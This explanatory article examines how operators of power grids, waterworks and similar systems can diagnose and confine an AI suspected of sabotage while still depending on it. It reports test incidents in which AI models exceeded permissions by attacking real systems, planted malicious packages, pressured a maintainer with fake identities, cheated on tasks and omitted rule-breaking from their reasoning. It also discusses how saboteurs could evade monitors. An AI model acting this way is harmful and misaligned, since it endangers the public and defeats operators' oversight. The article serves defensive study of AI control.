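# Containment versus operational dependence: what to do when an AI running a safety-critical system is suspected of sabotage

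## What is the problem when an AI that cannot simply be stopped comes under suspicion?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or wrong operation can kill or injure people or do grave damage. Examples include railways, aircraft, power grids, waterworks and hospital wards, and the organisations that run them have begun to give parts of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose the staff of one such organisation suspect their AI of working against them. It may do deliberate harm if they leave it in place, but people who rely on the service may suffer if they take it out. The difficulty of that choice depends a great deal on the machine.

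A train that has lost its driver or its signalling can brake to a halt, and its passengers are safe while engineers take as long as they need to find out what went wrong. (A train on fire in a long tunnel is an exception, since it is usually better off running on to the exit.) An aircraft at cruising height cannot stop. Over an ocean the nearest runway may be two or three hours away, and something has to fly the aircraft until it lands. A power grid is in an even worse position, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops far enough, protective equipment starts cutting off customers and power stations to save the rest of the grid. A total blackout is stable in a narrow sense, since the turbines and transformers can sit idle without damage, but water pumps stop, patients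 on ventilators at home have to rely on batteries, and restarting the grid can take days.

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain without endangering anyone. A train can reach one quickly by stopping, and an aircraft can reach one only after landing, but a power grid has none that is acceptable to the people who depend on it. A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state after a failure. In an ordinary train brake, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure. An airliner, for example, carries several flight-control computers so that it can keep flying if one fails. Switching a system off when in doubt is sound practice if the system is fail-safe, but it can kill people if the system has to be fail-operational.

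A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developer or operator did not intend. The developer is the company that makes the AI, and the operator is the organisation that runs the safety-critical system. Sabotage is harm to a system that the AI causes in pursuit of such a goal. If an AI opens the wrong valve because it misread a sensor, that is an accidental fault, however bad the result. Harm caused by an outside attacker who hijacks the AI is also not sabotage in this sense, although the people in the control room might see much the same thing on their screens.

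Containment means any measure that limits what a suspected AI can do. It includes confinement, which restricts the AI's access, authority or speed while it keeps working, and shutdown, which stops the AI. Stopping the AI doesn't necessarily stop the plant or service it controls, though people often confuse the two. If a grid company switches off a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand, its staff make a cruder forecast and the grid keeps running. Whether a service survives the loss of its AI depends on the fallback, which is the people, conventional automation, earlier version or other model that takes over the AI's work.

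An operator who suspects the AI faces two risks: the AI could cause harm if it stays in place, and removing it could also cause harm. The first risk grows with the AI's authority, and the second with *operational dependence*, the state in which a service cannot run safely, or at the needed level, without the AI. The two often rise together, because the connections that make an AI useful also give it more ways to cause harm. But an AI that only gives advice may be very hard to do without, while one that controls a valve may be easy to replace with a simple controller. The operator has to weigh these risks before anyone knows whether the AI is misaligned. If the suspicion turns out to be false, any harm caused by removing the AI will have been needless.

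### Forms of operational dependence

Some control work runs faster than people can follow. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued joint guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment). They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, also lists machine-speed decisions that outpace human approval. Nobody can take over such a task by hand. But speed alone does not create dependence on AI. Protective relays and turbine governors handled split-second work on power grids long before machine learning, and where they are still in place, removing an AI added on top of them may do little more than reduce efficiency.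 The agencies also note that AI may itself fail to meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment.

An operator can also come to depend on an AI for the volume of work it handles, though this form of dependence acts more slowly. The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating plant out of service, and another 200 for transmission equipment. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro estimates that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analyst time per outage day. A set of AI agents now goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the software with the California ISO, so the figures deserve some caution. Forty hours is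 a day's work for five people, and as long as the California ISO keeps those people, losing the agents would mean a difficult week. If the analysts move to other jobs, or the number of requests grows to fill the new capacity, losing the agents would be much harder to manage.

Hiring may not solve it either. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI agents for studies of how new power stations and large customers would connect to the grid, says demand for these studies is growing faster than the number of qualified engineers. AWS claims to have cut data preparation at the utility Duke Energy from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. A late connection study doesn't injure anyone. This kind of dependence becomes a safety matter only where the backlog itself is dangerous, as it would be on a hospital ward.

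Stopping the AI can also mean losing knowledge that only it holds. The Californian platform also shows how much spare generating capacity each area has, a view that Khuhro says did not exist before. Staff who come to plan around that view would lose it if the software were shut down. The problem is harder when a trained model has picked up regularities in a plant's behaviour that nobody has written down or can easily extract. CISA and ASD's ACSC link this opacity to longer recovery times and more complicated troubleshooting, and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

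Reliance on one supplier makes these problems worse. Thapa and colleagues describe how a single compromise upstream can reach many organisations that use the same model, software library or update channel. They are mainly concerned with attackers, but the point also applies to misalignment. Evidence against one copy of a model is evidence against every copy, and a rival product may run on the same model. Fail-operational design normally relies on backups that do not all fail for the same reason, so three copies of one misaligned model do not provide that protection. Operators can also become dependent on a supplier without choosing to, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that this AI may need an internet connection to work, and they advise operators to secure, by contract, control over when such features are on or off.

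### How far AI controls such systems in 2026

Most AI in these sectors still advises, and people act on the advice. Whether software is called an "assistant" or an "agent" is a poor guide to whether it only advises. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article on AI agents in grid operation, distinguishes the two by whether the software can only read data or also write it. The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has presented an "agent" for grid control rooms that, in its pilots, only reads data and calls fixed analysis tools, so it is in effect still an assistant. A pilot in the planning department of a German network company sounds far less sensitive, but it writes what it extracts from documents into the planning data.

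Restricting an AI to read-only access does not guarantee safety, because operators may act on its advice. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with an information source used by a grid company's AI assistant for incidents. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. A misaligned AI could in principle make the same kind of recommendation without any attacker, and where staff accept nearly every recommendation, advising them gives it almost as much influence as direct control would.

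The type of AI also matters. Older machine learning trains a model for a narrow task, such as forecasting demand or spotting a failing pump. A large language model is a general-purpose system that produces text and code, and a language-model agent is such a model with tools and permission to act on its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC place these on a standard map of industrial networks, which runs from level 0, the sensors and motors, to levels 4 and 5, the business offices. Machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

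For now, the AI systems that control machinery most directly are the least capable of sabotage in the sense used here. A small model that sorts sensor readings can fail badly, but it is hard to see how it could pursue a goal against its operators. Language-model agents more plausibly could, but they mostly do not control equipment directly. The problem becomes acute as they are given more direct control.

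In electricity it has shrunk somewhat in two years. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit examples of generative AI (the family that includes language models) in operational technology, although the energy sector was considering it for real-time control with humans in the loop. By 2026 the Californian agents were in daily production use, with human reviewers making the final decisions. Whether managing outage requests counts as operational technology is debatable, but the work feeds directly into decisions about which plant and lines are available. EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, offers a tool that lets control-room staff ask about grid alarms in plain English. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning can give the Texas grid operator's staff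 recommendations in real time. These systems all advise, and Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but still limited in real-time autonomous control, which utilities regard as too risky on security, regulatory and operational grounds.

Suppliers are preparing to go further. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they would develop agents for industrial plants. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that these agents would "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The agents are not yet deployed, and the companies say that staff will stay in control of critical decisions, but "initiate" suggests that the agents could start some actions themselves.

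Any estimate of the total deserves little weight. Idaho National Laboratory has graded grid-control products by how deeply AI is built into them, from "traditional" (no evidence of any) to "native" (part of the core functions). But the grades in INL's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* rest on vendors' public claims, which the laboratory has not tested and which it cautions may overstate what the products do. Regulators have only now begun to ask utilities about their AI. New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities on 17 September 2026 to file reports on their AI twice a year, with the first due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). An official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of such systems "a new risk category". The audit covers gas, water and electric companies, and *New York audits utility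 AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the regulators see a risk in "growing dependency". In neighbouring Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel have petitioned for a similar review. The attorney general says in WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) that his office knows utilities there use AI but that the extent is not public. Even a full answer from the utilities might miss some use, since employees also use AI tools that their employers have never approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

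Water is the least documented of these sectors. The sources that Crichton and colleagues reviewed in 2024 contained no current or near-term examples of AI in water companies' control or office systems, and the federal material was out of date. The lack of examples is stronger evidence of gaps in the records than of water companies not using AI. The New York reports may provide the first decent look at what one state's water companies use.

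The use of AI varies a good deal across the other sectors. In hospitals, AI mostly reads scans, drafts notes and flags patients who may be getting worse, and a clinician decides what to do. Some devices, such as insulin pumps that adjust the dose using a glucose sensor, act on the patient directly, but they rely largely on conventional control algorithms. Airliners fly on automation for much of every journey, but this is mostly older software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and certify. Learned models have stayed largely outside the flight controls.

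Road vehicles have gone furthest in giving AI control. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and learned models handle much of the perception and decision-making. A robotaxi can usually pull over, which makes it more like a train than an aircraft, although stopping on a level crossing or in a fast lane is not safe. The sectors that give AI the most control therefore don't necessarily have the worst version of the problem. A hospital or power grid that depends on an AI's advice could be in a worse position, even if the AI has far less autonomy.

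The official guidance and research described here contain no confirmed case of an AI sabotaging a safety-critical system that it controlled. This is only limited reassurance, because few language-model agents have had the opportunity and outsiders can see little of those that have. The question of AI sabotage is also new to the field. The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC lists ten kinds of AI risk in industrial plants, including manipulation by attackers, declining accuracy and overreliance, but not an AI with goals of its own. Thapa and colleagues do include misaligned objectives, under the heading of who holds control. They drew on 40 sources for that whole heading, compared with 157 for the new capabilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders.

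Much of the evidence on what to do therefore comes from related cases. Cyberattacks have forced operators to run plants with control systems they no longer trusted. Recalls of medical equipment have made doctors weigh using a suspect device against having none. In tests, researchers have given AI models the chance to sabotage a task and watched whether they did. Each case covers part of the problem. The hacked control systems had no aims of their own, the recalled devices could not adapt to being watched, and no patients or passengers depended on the models under test.

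## How can operators tell sabotage from an ordinary fault?

Suppose an AI that controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks doubles it one night. The staff notice and divert the water, and nobody falls ill. They then have to find out why the dose doubled, and at least six explanations fit.

If an AI adds too much chlorine to a tank, it may have responded sensibly to a probe that read too low. The software may contain an error, such as a mix-up of units after an update. The operator may have specified the goal badly, for example by setting a minimum chlorine level but no maximum, which might lead the AI to overdose to be safe. A human intruder may have sent the command through the AI's account. The AI may have followed an instruction that someone planted (prompt injection) in a document it reads, such as a supplier's delivery note. Or the AI may be misaligned and have overdosed the tank to pursue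 a goal that nobody gave it.

Safety engineers already have a way to sort most of these. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a hazard-analysis method that treats a plant as a control loop. They look for causes in the controller's decision rule, the controller's picture of the plant, the plant itself, and the sensors and actuators connecting the controller to the plant. At the waterworks, the bad probe is a sensor problem that gives the AI a false picture of the tank, while the mix-up of units is a flaw in the decision rule. But locating the fault doesn't settle whether the AI meant to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of their framework, and they stress that an AI can work exactly as its developer trained it and still create a hazard.

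The table gives the evidence that would point to each explanation and what the staff should do first.

| Explanation | Evidence that points to it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | A hand sample or a second probe disagrees with the reading the AI acted on | Stop using the sensor and rely on another; the AI can stay |
| Software error | The same inputs give the same wrong output every time, often since an update | Go back to the last good version |
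| Badly specified goal | The action satisfies the written instruction, and correcting the instruction ends it | Rewrite the instruction and put a hard limit on the dose |
| Human intruder | Commands come from an unfamiliar machine, or the AI's log shows no matching decision | Cut outside access, change passwords and save the logs |
| Injected instructions | The order to act appears in material that the AI had read | Block that source, clear the AI's memory and check other AIs that read it |
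| Misaligned AI | The inputs were true, the instruction was clear, nobody interfered, and the AI did it anyway | Restrict or stop the AI and treat other copies of the model as suspect |

Staff identify sabotage mostly by ruling out other explanations, which takes time. It is also hard to distinguish from a badly specified goal, since in both cases the AI pursues something the operator didn't want. One practical test is to correct the instruction and see whether the behaviour stops. For example, an AI that gave excessive doses because its instructions set no maximum should stop once they include one.

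A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Restoring last week's version won't fix a misaligned AI if both versions run on the same model, and reinstalling the system too quickly can erase logs that would have revealed an intruder. Staff are better off copying the records first, then starting with measures that help whatever the cause, such as taking a sample by hand and fitting a physical limit on the dosing pump.

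### Why the cause matters

The timing of ordinary faults is mostly unrelated to how much harm they would do, although heatwaves and storms do strain equipment just when people need it most. Engineers rely on this when they calculate how much protection a backup gives. If the main and standby pumps are each out of order for 1 hour in 100, and their faults are unrelated, both are out together for only 1 hour in 10,000. The calculation fails against a saboteur, which can wait until the standby is dismantled for repair and then stop the main pump. If the standby is out for 1 hour in 100, the saboteur would not have to wait long.

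Replacing a worn part usually fixes the fault, but if an AI damaged the part, it can damage the replacement too. An AI can also hide sabotage among the ordinary faults that every plant has by keeping the damage small and infrequent.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of sabotage that looked like malfunction. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how the worm sent commands to the plant's industrial controllers that changed the speed and pressure of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The machines "failed without apparent cause". Centrifuges are delicate and some break in normal use, so the staff could attribute the failures to ordinary breakage. The worm came to light only in 2010.

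Cary and Cebul explain that an attacker who wants to do physical damage must also keep operators from intervening, either by shutting down their screens or by showing them false readings. Dead screens reveal an attack quickly, whereas false readings leave time to repeat it. To check whether the process has changed, staff at many plants can use a data historian, a database that logs sensor readings and commands. It is good evidence only if the suspect cannot write to it. A mechanical relief valve with no network connection works whatever the computers show, and a water sample taken by hand doesn't depend on them either.

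A saboteur's mistakes can also look like ordinary faults. In 2017, a coding error in malware at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia sent the safety system into its fail-safe state and shut the plant down. An operator who blamed the shutdown on a glitch would have restarted the plant while the attackers still had access to its systems.

Past cyberattacks are an imperfect guide to sabotage by an AI. Human attackers have to learn how a plant works from outside, and Cary and Cebul report that some have spent as long as seven months on a target before striking. An AI that already runs the plant can skip most of that work. Analysts could work out Stuxnet's purpose once they had a copy, because its code was fixed, but it is harder to work out a large AI model's aims from a copy.

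### What an alarm is worth

No single observation can establish whether a failure is sabotage or an ordinary fault, so operators have to estimate probabilities, and people's intuitions about probability are often poor. A hypothetical example shows why.

Take 100,000 AI systems in control rooms, of which 100 are saboteurs. The prior probability that any one of them is a saboteur, meaning its probability before any evidence comes in, is therefore 1 in 1,000. An alarm catches 80% of saboteurs and falsely accuses 1% of honest systems. It goes off for 80 of the saboteurs and for 999 of the 99,900 honest systems. So of the 1,079 systems that set it off, only 80 are saboteurs, or about 7%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

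P(saboteur, given an alarm) = (0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.074

The alarm is fairly good, but 13 in 14 of the systems it flags are honest because honest systems are so much more common. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality checks the 1,079 flagged systems, it goes off for 64 of the 80 saboteurs and about 10 of the 999 honest systems. Saboteurs then make up 64 of the 74 systems flagged by both alarms, or about 86%.

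The probability rises from 7% to 86% only if the two alarms produce false alarms independently. If both rely on the same faulty probe, they will tend to go off together. Suppose an honest system that has set off the first alarm has a 50% chance of setting off the second, instead of 1%. About 500 honest systems then remain alongside the 64 saboteurs, and the probability rises only to 11%. If the second alarm always repeats the first, the probability stays at 7%. Two programs that analyse the same log, or two AI monitors that run on the same model, are therefore a poor pair. A laboratory test of the water and a record of network commands make a better pair, because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other.

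The frequency of checks also matters. With one check a day and a 1% false alarm rate, an honest system has an 88% chance of triggering at least two alarms in a year, assuming each day's result is independent. Two alarms spread over a year are therefore very weak evidence of sabotage, but two independent alarms about the same event are strong evidence.

The prior probability that a system is a saboteur matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for AIs that run physical plant. If 1 system in 100 were a saboteur, the chance that a given system was one would be 45% after a single alarm. If 1 in 10,000 were, it would be less than 1%.

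The 80% figure applies only to saboteurs that misbehave during the check, so a silent alarm lowers the probability of sabotage from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000 only if a saboteur would act then. One that is waiting for a better moment gives the alarm nothing to detect, and operators learn almost nothing from its good behaviour.

Even a 7% probability of sabotage may be enough to act on. That depends on the break-even probability, above which stopping the AI is expected to cause less harm than letting it continue. Precautions that cause little disruption make sense well below that level.

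### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Even an outrageous act may reveal little about its cause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.

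To find out why, Anthropic re-ran the model from key moments in the record, changing one detail each time. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of re-runs. A registration record showing a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data, and a forceful note in the instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently knew the company was real and assumed it had permission. Despite the damage, this is close to a case of a badly specified goal, and a clear prohibition is the right first response.

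Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Stronger hints that these systems were real made little difference, and it stopped only when Anthropic made the evidence unambiguous.

Good conduct on one occasion can also mislead operators. A model that Anthropic uses internally for research broke off its attack when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from that moment, the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time.

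A pattern of small harms takes longer to emerge, but it can reveal deliberate choice that a single event can't. Suppose a waterworks has had five overdoses, and three of them fell in the 1% of hours when the backup dosing pump was out of service. That would happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. Before accusing the AI, the staff should check what else happens in those hours. A maintenance crew that takes out the backup pump may also disturb the probe next to it, which could make overdoses cluster in those hours without any sabotage. People also easily find patterns after the fact, so the fair test is to write down the suspicion and see whether it predicts the next overdose.

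*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) builds a warning scale on the same idea. Its seven indicators include deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and gradual drift in behaviour. Isolated incidents in real use put the warning at level 2 of 5, and a consistent pattern across different deployments raises it to level 3. Level 4 covers evidence of deliberate concealment, or three or more indicators in a single case. The scale is meant for tracking AI in general, so a single waterworks can't use it to measure its own danger. It also counts drift alongside deception, although a model whose performance has slowly declined may only need retraining.

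Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators have an apparent statement of motive, which they never have with a pump. Anthropic's first account of its incidents relied heavily on these records. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July 2026 Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets believing that the targets were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn that conclusion. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the items to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, though it found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading.

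Questioning the model gives operators only weak evidence, because its answers can change easily depending on how it is questioned. Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm. It admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when promised that operators would not read the answer. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

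A record with no sign of sabotage is even weaker evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that models often broke the rules of a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it afterwards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. The small models that control equipment directly usually produce no written reasoning.

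Operators can run their own tests. At the waterworks, engineers could feed the recorded readings from the night of the overdose to an offline copy of the AI. If the readings were accurate and the copy doubles the dose again, a faulty sensor or an intruder becomes a less likely explanation. If the copy doesn't double the dose, the result is ambiguous, because a language model may give a different answer each time and may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic adds that its own re-runs start partway through an episode, so the model may just be continuing misconduct already in the record.

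### What tests of current models have found

In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test was a hacking challenge run 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

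The same rival explanations apply here as at the waterworks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. No one had told the agents what they could and couldn't do with the internet either, as OpenAI also mentions in its account. AISI counts both among the contributing causes. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so bad instructions cannot fully explain the misbehavior.

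AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a fully simulated environment and again with the cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others will install. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI also tried the remedy for a badly specified goal by rewriting the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

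Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This result may matter more to a control room than the headline figure, because a lot of industrial software acknowledges messages automatically, and a tired operator may acknowledge them without much thought.

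Milder rule-breaking is common. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

In OpenAI's own simulation, by contrast, which was built on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday work and worse in a hard hacking challenge. An operator needs to know which of these its own plant resembles when something goes wrong. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*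 notes that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, which appear in the system card, so operators who read only the announcement would have missed the problem.

Developers have also begun to publish reports on the risk that their models will commit sabotage. Anthropic's first, in 2025, judged the risk very low but not negligible. Such reports depend on what the developer has had a chance to see. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's account, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic also concedes that its checks before releasing Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as serious as it later found.

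These tests provide only limited evidence of how an AI would behave when running a waterworks. The testers asked the models to hack something, which is not part of a dosing controller's job, and switched off safeguards that the released versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they were given, as an AI trying to make the water supply fail would. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks the consequences are real. The tests also didn't examine whether a model could keep physical damage within the normal rate of breakdowns, as Stuxnet did for a time.

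The tendency to press on when a task is very hard or impossible seems most likely to carry over. A grid AI ordered to meet demand when there isn't enough generation is in a similar position, and it might override a limit to meet the target. That could damage equipment even if the AI didn't intend to.

Before investigators clear an AI with strong hacking skills because it had no access to the valve that moved, they need to check that the access limits held. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated office network in every completed run, with no planted weakness to find. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading this as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and an industrial plant is a different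 target from an office network.

Serious misconduct by other copies of a model raises the prior probability of sabotage. If the AI at the waterworks runs on a model that has done serious harm elsewhere, the staff might reasonably start from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The probability of sabotage after a single alarm would then be 45% instead of 7%. This evidence is weaker the more the versions and their work differ. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

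The frequency of misconduct also varies enormously with the setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work for signs of unintended internet access and found only the four incidents it already knew about, while AISI saw misconduct in 10 of 122 runs. Most of Anthropic's records gave the model little opportunity for this kind of harm, so the rate for an AI with both opportunity and pressure could be far higher. The illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000 lies somewhere between these two rates and has little other support.

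Operators will rarely have time to determine whether a fault is sabotage before they act. AISI isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but on 23 October it was still publishing its analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

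## How can a suspected AI be confined while it keeps working?

An operator can confine a suspected AI before anyone knows what went wrong. At the waterworks whose AI doubled the chlorine dose, the measures range from some that customers would never notice to one that leaves every decision to people.

### From frozen updates to advice only

The staff can start by freezing the AI, which means it gets no new versions from the developer, no retraining on recent data and no memory carried over between sessions. The AI under investigation then stays the same as the one that left the evidence, and it can't build on notes from earlier sessions. This causes few problems at first, but after a month or two the AI's forecasts no longer fit the season, known security holes stay open, and someone has to tell the AI every morning about things like a pump under repair. Freezing doesn't change any goal the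 AI already has, and it fails if the AI can write anything that it later reads, since even a comment on a maintenance ticket can serve as memory.

Cutting outside connections stops the AI from sending data out, taking instructions from elsewhere or attacking other organisations. It also shuts out a human intruder, so it helps even before staff know whether the AI or an intruder is responsible. The waterworks loses its weather forecasts and the supplier's remote support. If the model runs in the developer's data centre, cutting these connections amounts to shutting it down. Isolation usually fails because someone has overlooked a connection, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. Staff should therefore try to reach the internet from the AI's own machine rather than rely on the network diagram.

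The AI still has its tools inside the plant. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In its playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate an AI's affordances, its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, which are what it may do with them. For instance, an AI might be able to open a social media site without having permission to post there. The researchers advise checking whether the task needs each affordance, then working through everything that affordance makes possible, good and bad. Permissions should be the minimum for the job, a rule security engineers call least privilege. The dosing AI has to read the chlorine probes and set the pump. It doesn't need an email account, the right to create new users or the ability to run its own code. The ability to run code should probably be removed first, because an AI that can run any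 code it likes can act without its overseers knowing.

The playbook also covers the deployment context, meaning what job the AI does and where. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure as high-stakes because faults there do severe harm and can spread before people can respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. During an incident, an operator may be able to change which plants the AI runs. It could leave the AI running a plant that fills a reservoir, where staff have a day or two to catch bad water, and put people in charge of the plant that feeds the mains directly.

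Removing an AI's tools creates work for the staff, who have to place orders and write maintenance tickets themselves. They also have to check what else relies on a tool before they withdraw it from a running plant. Stix and colleagues expect pressure to relax such limits as AI becomes more useful, and they warn that a capable AI might talk people into giving access back. It could do this without lying, since a claim like "I could fix tonight's low pressure if I had access to the valve" may well be true.

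These measures leave the AI in control of the dosing pump, which it needs to do its job, but the staff can limit how far and how fast it changes the dose. Control engineers call a limit on size *clamping*, which replaces a command outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for a range from −1 to 1 as max(−1, min(1, u)), where u is the command. If the normal dose is 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the staff might set limits of 0.5 and 1.5 and a maximum change of 0.1 an hour. The AI then can't double the normal dose, and it needs five hours to reach either limit. Staff who test the water every two hours will have at least two samples by then.

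The same cap also delays changes that the plant needs quickly. If a storm washes sewage into the river, the right dose may be 1.5 straight away, but the cap spreads the increase over five hours unless a person overrides it. Caps also don't prevent some kinds of harm. Valves that each move within their limits can still burst pipes if they open and close in a rhythm that sends pressure waves through the mains. An AI can also do harm while staying within every limit by leaving the dose unchanged as the river gets dirtier. The limits have to be in the pump's own controller, or better still in a mechanical stop, because an AI may be able to change limits in its own software.

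Human approval should stop any command that a competent person would recognise as harmful, provided that person has time to check it. If the AI sends 60 commands an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly, three people have to check commands full time. A lone operator must either let the queue grow or approve commands without checking them, and most people will start approving them unchecked after seeing a few hundred harmless ones.

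Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, ran into the same difficulty when they applied safety engineering methods to an AI coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they pieced together from public documents. Their analysis therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it at any real firm. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent that acts much faster, and whether reviewers could read all the changes it makes. Even a correct intervention is useless if it comes too late, so a veto at the waterworks has to arrive before the water leaves the plant.

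Operators can make approval more manageable by reserving it for large or unusual commands, or by approving an hour's plan at once, but small commands then go through unseen. They also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. A command that goes ahead automatically after two minutes hasn't been reviewed, but letting it lapse can stop the service. The approver needs readings that don't come from the AI. The approval should release the command directly in the equipment, because the AI could misinterpret a message sent back to it. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission.

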